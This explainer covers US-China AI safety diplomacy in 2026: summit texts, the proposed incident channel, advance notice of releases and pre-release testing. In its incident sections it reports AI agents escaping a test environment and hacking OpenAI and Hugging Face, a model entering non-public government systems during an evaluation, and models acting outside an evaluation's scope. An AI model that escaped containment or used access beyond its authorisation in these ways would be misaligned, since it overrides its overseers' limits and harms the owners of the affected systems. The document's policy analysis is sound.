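# Advance notice, pre-release testing or a pause: what the United States and China could agree on AI safety

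## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2026 their governments opened an official dialogue about the risks of its most advanced forms. By late November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year. They had promised to keep exchanging views about AI and to set up a line for either government to alert the other to a serious AI incident. Those who want more from the dialogue disagree about what to ask for next. Some would begin with small measures that each side can check, such as warnings about incidents and tests of models before release. Others think the danger is large enough that governments should seek a pause, or at least a slowdown, in development.

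### The technology and the terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Companies train such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well on very large amounts of data. Training takes thousands of specialised chips, which is why export controls on chips come up alongside safety at almost every US-China meeting. The frontier moves as the technology improves, so any agreement about frontier models needs a threshold that someone keeps up to date. Because the capability is general, a model that writes good software can usually find weaknesses in other people's software too, and a government cannot easily have one ability without the other.

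Officials and experts in both countries worry that non-state actors could misuse powerful AI models. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Chinese specialists described a similar danger that week, and the newsletter aisafetychina collected their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. These views are not official policy, but they help shape the debate inside China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that cyber and biological attack capabilities could spread to non-state actors, and that either government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Analysts at the China Institutes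 of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, warned that humans could lose control of AI, with consequences for areas ranging from nuclear security to finance.

The two governments also worry about each other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side in the AI talks, regards a technological lead over China as a safety measure in itself. After the November summit, he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails, according to a summary by aisafetychina.

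A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a notification or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting forces or technology. The idea comes from military affairs, where a state might tell its neighbour about an exercise beforehand so that the neighbour is less likely to mistake it for an invasion. For AI, one candidate is advance notice, in which one government tells the other before a specified event, such as the release of a model above an agreed capability. Another is an incident channel, a standing line for alerting the other government to a serious event involving an AI system.

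Pre-release testing means evaluating a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer makes it available to users. Testers might check whether the model can break into a computer network or give useful help to someone trying to make a weapon. Two governments can compare their testing methods without access to each other's models, or one can let the other's experts test a model directly, which requires much more trust. Bessent has spoken publicly about comparing methods.

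A pause goes further than any of these. It is an agreed halt to training or deploying models above a threshold, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Pacing means slowing frontier development by agreement without stopping it. Both would limit the technology itself, so each government would want to know that the other was holding back. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, and much of the dispute is about how much verification each measure needs.

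### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks helped lead to a statement later that year on human control over nuclear weapons. After that, according to aisafetychina, the two governments had no formal discussion of AI risks for two years.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that, during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. It gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, and said the talks aimed to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at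 a wider agenda, calling for a "race to the top" on safety and advising both countries to check the brakes before setting off.

Bessent also told CNBC that keeping the American lead in AI was "of utmost importance", and that the Chinese government wanted to discuss guardrails only because of this lead, as Lawder reported. By July, when news of a planned dialogue became public, Chinese state media and analysts were arguing the opposite, that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was getting ahead. They cited the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month, according to Asia Times (2026). Each account let a government present the talks at home as a concession by the other.

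Bessent had expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks of the May summit, or by mid-July at the latest. The Chinese government never confirmed that timetable. The next official talks on AI with a known date took place in September, in the days before Xi's return visit.

### The September texts

On 20 September Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and he spoke of moving towards more transparency between the world's first and second AI powers. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

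Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, with the main talks at the White House on the 24th. Trump lowered expectations that day. He said AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi was warmer about cooperation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries should draw on each other's strengths rather than guard against each other, that they should jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that AI must stay under human control.

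The White House published its account of the outcome, a *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on 25 September, and Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its sentences on the dialogue. The Chinese version followed a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI passages in the two documents match almost word for word, which suggests that negotiators agreed on a common text and each government then adapted it.

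| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |
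| Testing of models | no mention | no mention |

The most visible difference is that the American text says "superintelligence" rather than "AI". The White House uses the word for artificial intelligence in general, whereas researchers generally use it for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. In the researchers' sense, the American text would cover nothing that exists today. Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, and on 29 September he signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as a second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The administration also said that Xi had agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese documents have kept "AI". The two governments therefore almost certainly mean the same technology, though neither text specifies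 which systems the agreement covers.

The difference between "by November" and "in November" could be a translator's choice. The word "next" is harder to explain, because it implies that a first exchange had already happened. The most likely candidate is the New York meeting, which the state newspaper China Daily covered in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Yet on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not correct the premise that the first meeting was still to come or give a date, and advised the reporter to ask the responsible department. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported the exchange in *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

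AI was a modest part of the September package, the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list. The same document records a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judges that the summit brought no major breakthrough, though the analysts it quotes valued the working-level contacts. One of them, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw an effort to make stability between the countries depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

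### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the American side expected the two governments to compare their methods of testing advanced models before release and to share ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also described the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

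This was a statement of American hopes. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed testing or human authority as areas of work. Xi has often spoken about human control of AI, so human authority should cause little trouble. Testing has no such support in the official Chinese statements of September and November, so for now it remains an unanswered American proposal.

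On 16 November, six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes the meeting's tone as warm and quotes the consultant George Chen's view that it was easier to show results on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

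Three accounts of what the leaders agreed about AI differ. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. That account contains nothing about minimum guardrails or military decisions.

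The military point would be the most substantial of the three if it held. So far it rests on a television interview with one American official, Bessent, whose wording shifted as he spoke. AsiaOne quotes him as referring first to human involvement in "any military decisions" and then to a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second would not.

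It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place, because the two governments could have meant either the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen or a separate session of officials. Prokerala read the September text as referring to the leaders' meeting, and Bessent's speech fits that reading, since he said the meeting would advance the dialogue. In that case, the exchange took place on 19 November and produced the statements above, though the Chinese account of the day mentions no new document on AI. If the governments meant a separate session, there is no confirmation that it took place. They had announced no date for one by 17 November, according to EconoTimes, and neither Xinhua's nor Reuters' report of the summit describes one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

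### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have promised, but they have not publicly explained how it would work. When the White House announced it, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what kind of notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert.

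Bessent's descriptions also leave the scope open. In September he spoke of incidents that could affect national security. In November, according to the summary of his speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. An event can fit one description but not the other. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model belonging to the American company OpenAI entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The event certainly involved an American model, but it is much harder to see it as a matter of American or Chinese national security, and nothing published so far establishes whether US officials should contact China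 about such an event.

The lack of an agreed response to an alert may matter more than the threshold for sending one. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. If the two governments haven't agreed on what a warning means, the recipient has to guess at the sender's motive, which the channel is meant to prevent.

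### Where the two presidents stand on regulation

As of November 2026, Trump accepts minimum guardrails on AI in principle, though in September he wanted to leave matters as they were. On the day he accepted them, he also said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or hold back the technology and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. He has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up.

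Xi emphasizes safety and cooperation. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call there for human control. The contrast is real, but the official accounts of Xi's remarks in September and November contain no proposal to pause or slow development and no offer of inspection. Asked on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to continue it but upheld the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

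Advocates of small steps would build on the September promises with advance notice of releases and some form of shared testing. Advocates of a pause or slower pace believe that such steps would not address the main danger. Critics in both capitals distrust even these steps, either because they expect the other government to cheat or because they suspect that safety talks are a pretext for holding their own country back.

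## The case for starting small: advance notice of releases and incidents

Advocates of small steps take the rivalry between the United States and China as given. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) start from the view that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. On that view, the useful measures are those each government would want to keep even while distrusting the other. The simplest are advance notice of a powerful model's release and an alert when something has gone wrong.

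### Why the advocates do not rely on trust

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes an approach called "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks of its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks would help both sides test for dangerous abilities and let each see what precautions the other takes. Without that knowledge, Sheehan argues, leaders in each country will assume the other has abandoned safety to win.

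American officials could learn from talks with their Chinese counterparts without taking them at their word. In Sheehan's experience of such dialogues, participants can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards against it. An official who has only a slogan about biological weapons will struggle to discuss how to test whether a model could help build one. A detailed discussion is evidence of competence rather than good intentions, and Sheehan accepts that it does not guarantee action.

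Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar argument from the Chinese side. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes his view that an alert system needs no "strategic mutual trust", only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. In the same article, the consultant George Chen says that anything substantive will come only once the two sides trust each other. They disagree less than it seems, because Chen has in mind subjects such as AI weapons and distillation (training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities). On those subjects a government would have to give something up, whereas an alert only requires it to share some information.

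Several advocates also want to keep bargaining out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point to the 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons. In their reading, each government already wanted that policy for its own reasons and they negotiated only when and where to announce it, so neither could use the threat of abandoning it as leverage on other issues. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if China offers safety work only in return for looser chip controls. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the American side left those controls out when Bessent proposed the alert system in September.

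Small steps also do little harm if the other side cheats. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September promises would not restrain innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they have no enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. If China hid an accident, the United States would know no less than it does today. It would have given away only the information in its own messages, which is a good reason to keep them short. A channel could also create false reassurance, because a government that hears nothing on it may conclude that nothing has happened.

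American companies already publish much of what a notice might contain. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty American and Chinese AI companies and found that 60% of the American firms, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks involving their products. So the United States would probably learn more from an exchange than China would, provided Chinese companies tell their government what they do not tell the public.

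The advocates' last argument is that small steps build the staff and vocabulary that larger agreements need. At the Geneva talks in 2024, MacCarthy and Schonander recall, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to trade and politics. Regular notices would require both governments to appoint people who can read a technical report and to agree on what counts as an incident. MacCarthy and Schonander put red lines and limits on releases last, after a period of confidence-building. In July they thought even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to hope for in the next phase. Ten weeks later the two presidents agreed to set up an incident channel without red lines.

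### How a notice would work

Notice before a release and an alert after an incident serve different purposes but follow the same route. A company tells its own government about the planned release or the incident. If an agency there decides that the event meets the agreed threshold, it sends a standard message to its counterpart in the other country. The counterpart confirms receipt, passes the message to technical staff and can ask questions.

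| | Notice before a release | Alert after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | planned release of a model above an agreed capability | serious harm, or loss of control over a system |
| Content | developer, date, broad abilities, safeguards | system involved, type of failure, whether it is contained, who may be affected |
| Deadline | days or weeks before the release | hours after discovery |
| What the receiver may do | strengthen defences, ask questions | protect its own systems, delay retaliation, ask questions |
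| What it prevents | surprise, and worst-case guesses about a rival's new model | mistaking an accident for an attack, and further spread |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos shows what notice before a release could do. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Instead it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that no Chinese institution was among them and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. With notice a few weeks before the announcement, Chinese network operators would have known before the rest of the world to expect a wave of newly discovered flaws, even though China would still not have had the model.

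A release is the easiest trigger to check, since anyone can compare the date of the notice with the model's release date. But a release trigger would miss models that a company uses only internally. A large training run, defined by the computing power it uses, could serve as an earlier trigger. That would reveal a company's plans months ahead, when even the developer does not know what the model will be able to do. A trigger based on the model's capabilities comes closest to the danger, but it needs tests whose results both governments accept.

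The two governments could also choose between reporting on fixed dates and giving notice whenever something happens. When the US Commerce Department considered requiring developers to report on advanced models and computing clusters, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, warned that quarterly reports could miss sudden breakthroughs. It recommended that the department also be able to request reports between the scheduled ones. A bilateral arrangement would face the same problem, which would be harder to solve because neither government could compel the other to answer.

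China already requires companies to register and test their models, and the United States has a voluntary review before release, which a June 2026 executive order began to formalise. Officials in both countries could use the information from these procedures to write a brief notice.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* proposes that governments report any AI failure that kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000, or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure for more than an hour. Each report would be due within 48 hours and would describe the model, the failure, whether it was contained, its impact and the planned follow-up. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

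The financial threshold is probably too low. An ordinary software fault at a large company can cost more than $200,000, and officials who receive a message about every such fault will stop reading them carefully. All the thresholds also require harm, so a model that escaped its developer's control but had not yet damaged anything would not count. The industry body Frontier Model Forum (2026) recommends separating reportable incidents from near-misses and other warning signs, which may still matter for safety. Two governments could send urgent alerts about reportable incidents and discuss the warning signs at regular meetings.

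### The IAPS design for an incident channel

Two IAPS researchers, Elmgren and Koh, published the most detailed public design after the Beijing summit in May. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, proposes a line for urgent technical messages between civilian agencies. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model's gradual loss of accuracy.

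Existing hotlines are poorly suited to this purpose, in their view. The people who answer them lack the expertise to judge an AI incident, and a call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice. The two countries have no shared definitions or procedures for AI. The hotlines also fail when relations are bad. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after military aircraft from the two countries collided in 2001.

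Elmgren and Koh propose a narrow channel that officials would use routinely, so that the contacts still work in an emergency. Participation would be voluntary, and no message would oblige either side to act. The channel would cover dangers that both governments share, including loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft of models by third parties and accidental effects across borders. It would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state, and could not be used to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. It would have three tiers, based on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them.

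The State Department could lead for the United States, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The State Department already runs the American end of a nuclear notification centre, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs could be the counterpart, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh also consider having the regulator lead instead, which would get messages to technical experts sooner.

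This pairing would be less tidy in practice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds several American bodies competing to lead model evaluation, and a Chinese system in which at least eight ministries, agencies and networks have a stake but none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for example, does much of the technical work behind the Cyberspace Administration's rules, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* An alert could reach the designated office in minutes but go unanswered for days while other agencies decided who should respond.

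In a September paper for IAPS, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a larger structure, a standing forum that would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for incident notices and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups with technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Including companies matters because a government may have nothing to report without the developers. It also addresses a complaint by Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who told Lim and Kok that the American alert proposal lacked private-sector involvement.

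Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Those talks took place for more than two decades, but they were suspended in 2022 because of a dispute over Taiwan and resumed only later, the South China Morning Post reported. Elmgren and Koh's design would reduce the risk of such a suspension by placing the channel in civilian agencies, which may be less exposed to political shocks than armed forces. No one has tested whether a civilian AI channel would survive a crisis over Taiwan.

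The exclusion of hostile acts creates a harder problem. In the first hours after an AI system attacks a network, the victim usually cannot tell whether a government ordered the attack. Its most urgent need is to ask the other government whether it was responsible, which comes very close to assigning blame. The channel would have to allow that question and a factual reply, or the two governments could not use it in the cases where a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

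### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of an environment where OpenAI was running them. They hacked OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to Lim and Kok and the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, cited the incident as a reason for sustained communication between the US and Chinese governments.

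There is no public sign that the US government notified China, and neither of those accounts gives a date when OpenAI told American officials. No dedicated channel existed yet, so any message in July would have had to go through an embassy or an older hotline.

A useful notice could have been very short. It would have named OpenAI as the developer and stated that its agents had left their test environment and entered another company's systems without permission. It would also have stated whether OpenAI had regained control, whether the agents had touched Chinese users' models or accounts, and whom Chinese officials could call with questions. Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face, so their engineers would have had reason to check for tampering.

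Such a message would have revealed that OpenAI's agents could work together on an intrusion and that the company had failed to contain them. Both facts became public anyway. It could have left out the method of entry, which would have been the sensitive part. The main harm to OpenAI would have been embarrassment, and the US government would have had to make an awkward admission about a leading American company.

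The published rules may not have required an alert. Elmgren and Koh's definition requires danger to life or property on a scale that needs an urgent response, and a contained intrusion at one company may not meet it. Under the thresholds in *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, whether an alert was required would depend on the financial loss and on whether a model-sharing platform counts as critical infrastructure. Yet the escape of hundreds of agents is the kind of event that advocates of a channel have in mind. A better rule would require an alert for any loss of control, without waiting for anyone to measure the damage.

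The deadline for reporting an incident should run from its discovery, because a 48-hour limit that starts with the incident can expire before the developer knows about it. Anthropic found only afterwards that its own models had compromised three organisations in July, according to the German Marshall Fund. A reciprocal rule might also have required China to notify the United States about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The German Marshall Fund lists it among the models that acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation.

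In this case a notice would probably have made little difference to relations between the two governments, because the known victims were not Chinese institutions. If the agents had entered a Chinese bank, its security staff would have seen an intrusion by hundreds of coordinated programs belonging to an American company. A prompt message from Washington would then have been one of the few pieces of evidence that the intrusion was an accident.

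### The cryptographic weaknesses

The disclosures of December 2026 pose a different problem, because nothing had malfunctioned. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing models they had not released when they discovered, separately from one another, that some of the cryptographic methods behind internet security had mathematical flaws. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

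On 2 December three US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and urged organisations to move faster to newer standards. The companies confirmed three days later that the discoveries were theirs. The Chinese newspaper 澎湃新闻 reported the warning on 3 December in *美政府：AI最新进展尚未对加密系统构成“即时且广泛的威胁* (2026), and state television followed a day later with CGTN's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026). The Record reported that week that the United States had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The companies' statement does not mention China, and there is no public sign that Chinese officials heard anything before the agencies' announcement.

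The incident channel IAPS designed would not clearly have covered this event, because a deliberate test that produces an alarming result is neither a malfunction nor a misuse. Notice before a release would not have covered it either, since the companies had not released the models. Only a capability trigger, or the routine exchange of information on risks that Godek and Elmgren recommend, would have covered it.

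If such a trigger had existed, a notice to Beijing in November could have stated that AI models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, that the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that operators should switch to them quickly. The US government told everyone roughly the same thing on 2 December. Chinese banks and websites depend on much of the same cryptography, so China had a defensive interest in hearing it.

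Even sharing that much before the public announcement would have carried a risk. It would have revealed to China how capable the unreleased American models were and that there was a weakness to find. Knowing that a mathematical weakness exists makes it considerably easier to look for, and Chinese researchers could have acted on the hint. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reported that Chinese models had helped to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposed Chinese security standards. Those standards were experimental rather than widely used, but finding weaknesses in either kind takes closely related skills. Naming the affected algorithm would have been far more dangerous, because an intelligence service could have used the information against anyone who had not yet switched to another one.

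For these reasons the United States was probably right not to give China private details in advance, but a bilateral message on the day of the announcement could still have been useful. The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, issued its own notice on 2 December warning of a "significant threat" to encryption. The joint statement by the three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Chinese officials who read both documents had the same difficulty, and more reason to suspect that the NSA was concealing a new weapon.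 A technical contact could have explained which statement applied to which systems without revealing anything about the flaws.

### Misread signals and the lack of a duty to act

A notice can cause a misunderstanding. An official told DefenseScoop (2024), in its coverage of unofficial US-China talks on military AI, that a country whose forces suffered from the other's AI accident would typically assume intent. The country that owned the system could not prove otherwise unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. An attacker would also say it was an accident. Notice before a release is similarly ambiguous, because a government that announces a model with strong hacking abilities may be giving a courteous warning or making a threat.

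Routine use of a channel is the best available remedy, because officials who have exchanged dozens of ordinary messages in the same format can more easily recognise an unusual one and know whom to ask about it. A developer that keeps secure records of what its AI agents did can also share some of them to support its account, rather than relying on its word alone. None of this helps if one side refuses to answer, and once a channel exists, refusing to answer is also a signal. China has left hotline calls unanswered to show displeasure.

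Other critics object that a notice changes nothing if no one is required to act on it. Harjani told Lim and Kok that an alert system would do little to reduce competition between the two countries' companies. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued before the September talks that the two governments should also begin to discuss how to moderate the speed of AI development. Among the advocates, Lonergan says the channel would not change the AI balance, and Sheehan admits that safety in parallel might not be enough.

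Whether notice is enough depends on the danger. It can be enough to keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, because the government receiving it already has good reason to avoid an unnecessary conflict. It can also be enough when a warning gives a network operator time to fix a vulnerability. But if the danger is that companies are building systems they cannot control, the other government learns of a failure from an alert, but the alert does not delay the next, more capable model.

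The two governments could accept some duties that would not limit anyone's technology. They could promise to acknowledge an alert within an hour, put a technical expert on the line the same day, and meet afterwards to review what happened. Godek and Elmgren already include consultation and review after an incident among their forum's functions. A promise to acknowledge an alert would be easy to check, since the sender would know within the hour whether the other side had kept it.

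## Letting the other side test a model before release

The other government learns from a notice only what a developer believes about its own model. If the other country's experts could test the model before release, they would depend less on the developer's word. The least intrusive arrangement is API access, in which testers send inputs to the model over a network and receive its outputs while the model stays on the developer's computers.

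There appears to be no detailed public plan for giving American and Chinese testers such access to each other's frontier models. Officials and experts have mostly proposed exchanging methods, as Bessent did in November. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts shared approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading human control, among the most valuable things the dialogue could produce. It would leave the less sensitive parts to Track II dialogues between unofficial experts. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange testing protocols and techniques for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. On the Chinese side, Tsinghua CISS considers cyber and biological misuse by non-state actors the logical starting point for confidence-building measures in general.

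The most far-reaching proposal is in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). A neutral technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model, including Chinese ones, against them before release. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* likewise suggests admitting Chinese models to the American market once they pass an assessment. Both proposals set rules for market access, and neither would let a Chinese government tester examine an unreleased American model. MacCarthy's first step is to share information about risks and methods without expecting any agreement.

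### Three grades of exchange

Two governments could just compare testing methods. They could also each run the same tests at home and share the results, or give each other's testers direct access to models.

| | Comparing methods | Same tests at home | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | descriptions of tests and scoring | test questions and scores | queries and answers |
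| What each side learns | whether the other knows how to look for a danger | how the other's model scored, on its own tester's word | how the model behaves |
| Main weakness | no information about any particular model | a careless or dishonest tester can report a good score | the developer exposes its model and the tester exposes its questions |

Comparing methods is useful because even American companies lack a common scale for the dangers they find. In June 2026 Anthropic pointed out that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily someone else could find it. American and Chinese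 testers could agree on a similar scale without showing each other their models.

Having each country run the same tests at home requires more preparation. A model can fail a hacking task on its first attempt and succeed on its twentieth, or succeed only when the testers give it better tools. Two laboratories with the same questions can therefore report very different scores for equally capable models. The governments would have to agree on the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, and exchange full records of some test runs so that each could see how hard the other's testers had tried.

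### What each government already tests

American testing is voluntary. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share early AI models with U.S.* reports that CAISI reached agreements with three more companies on 5 May 2026. The companies provide early access to new models and switch off or reduce the safeguards for the tests, because a model with its safeguards on may refuse tasks it is able to do. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still pressing Meta to join the review programme seven weeks later.

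President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second track run largely by security agencies. They must build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

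Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A Chinese official who wanted to compare methods would therefore have little American material to read. The framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release.

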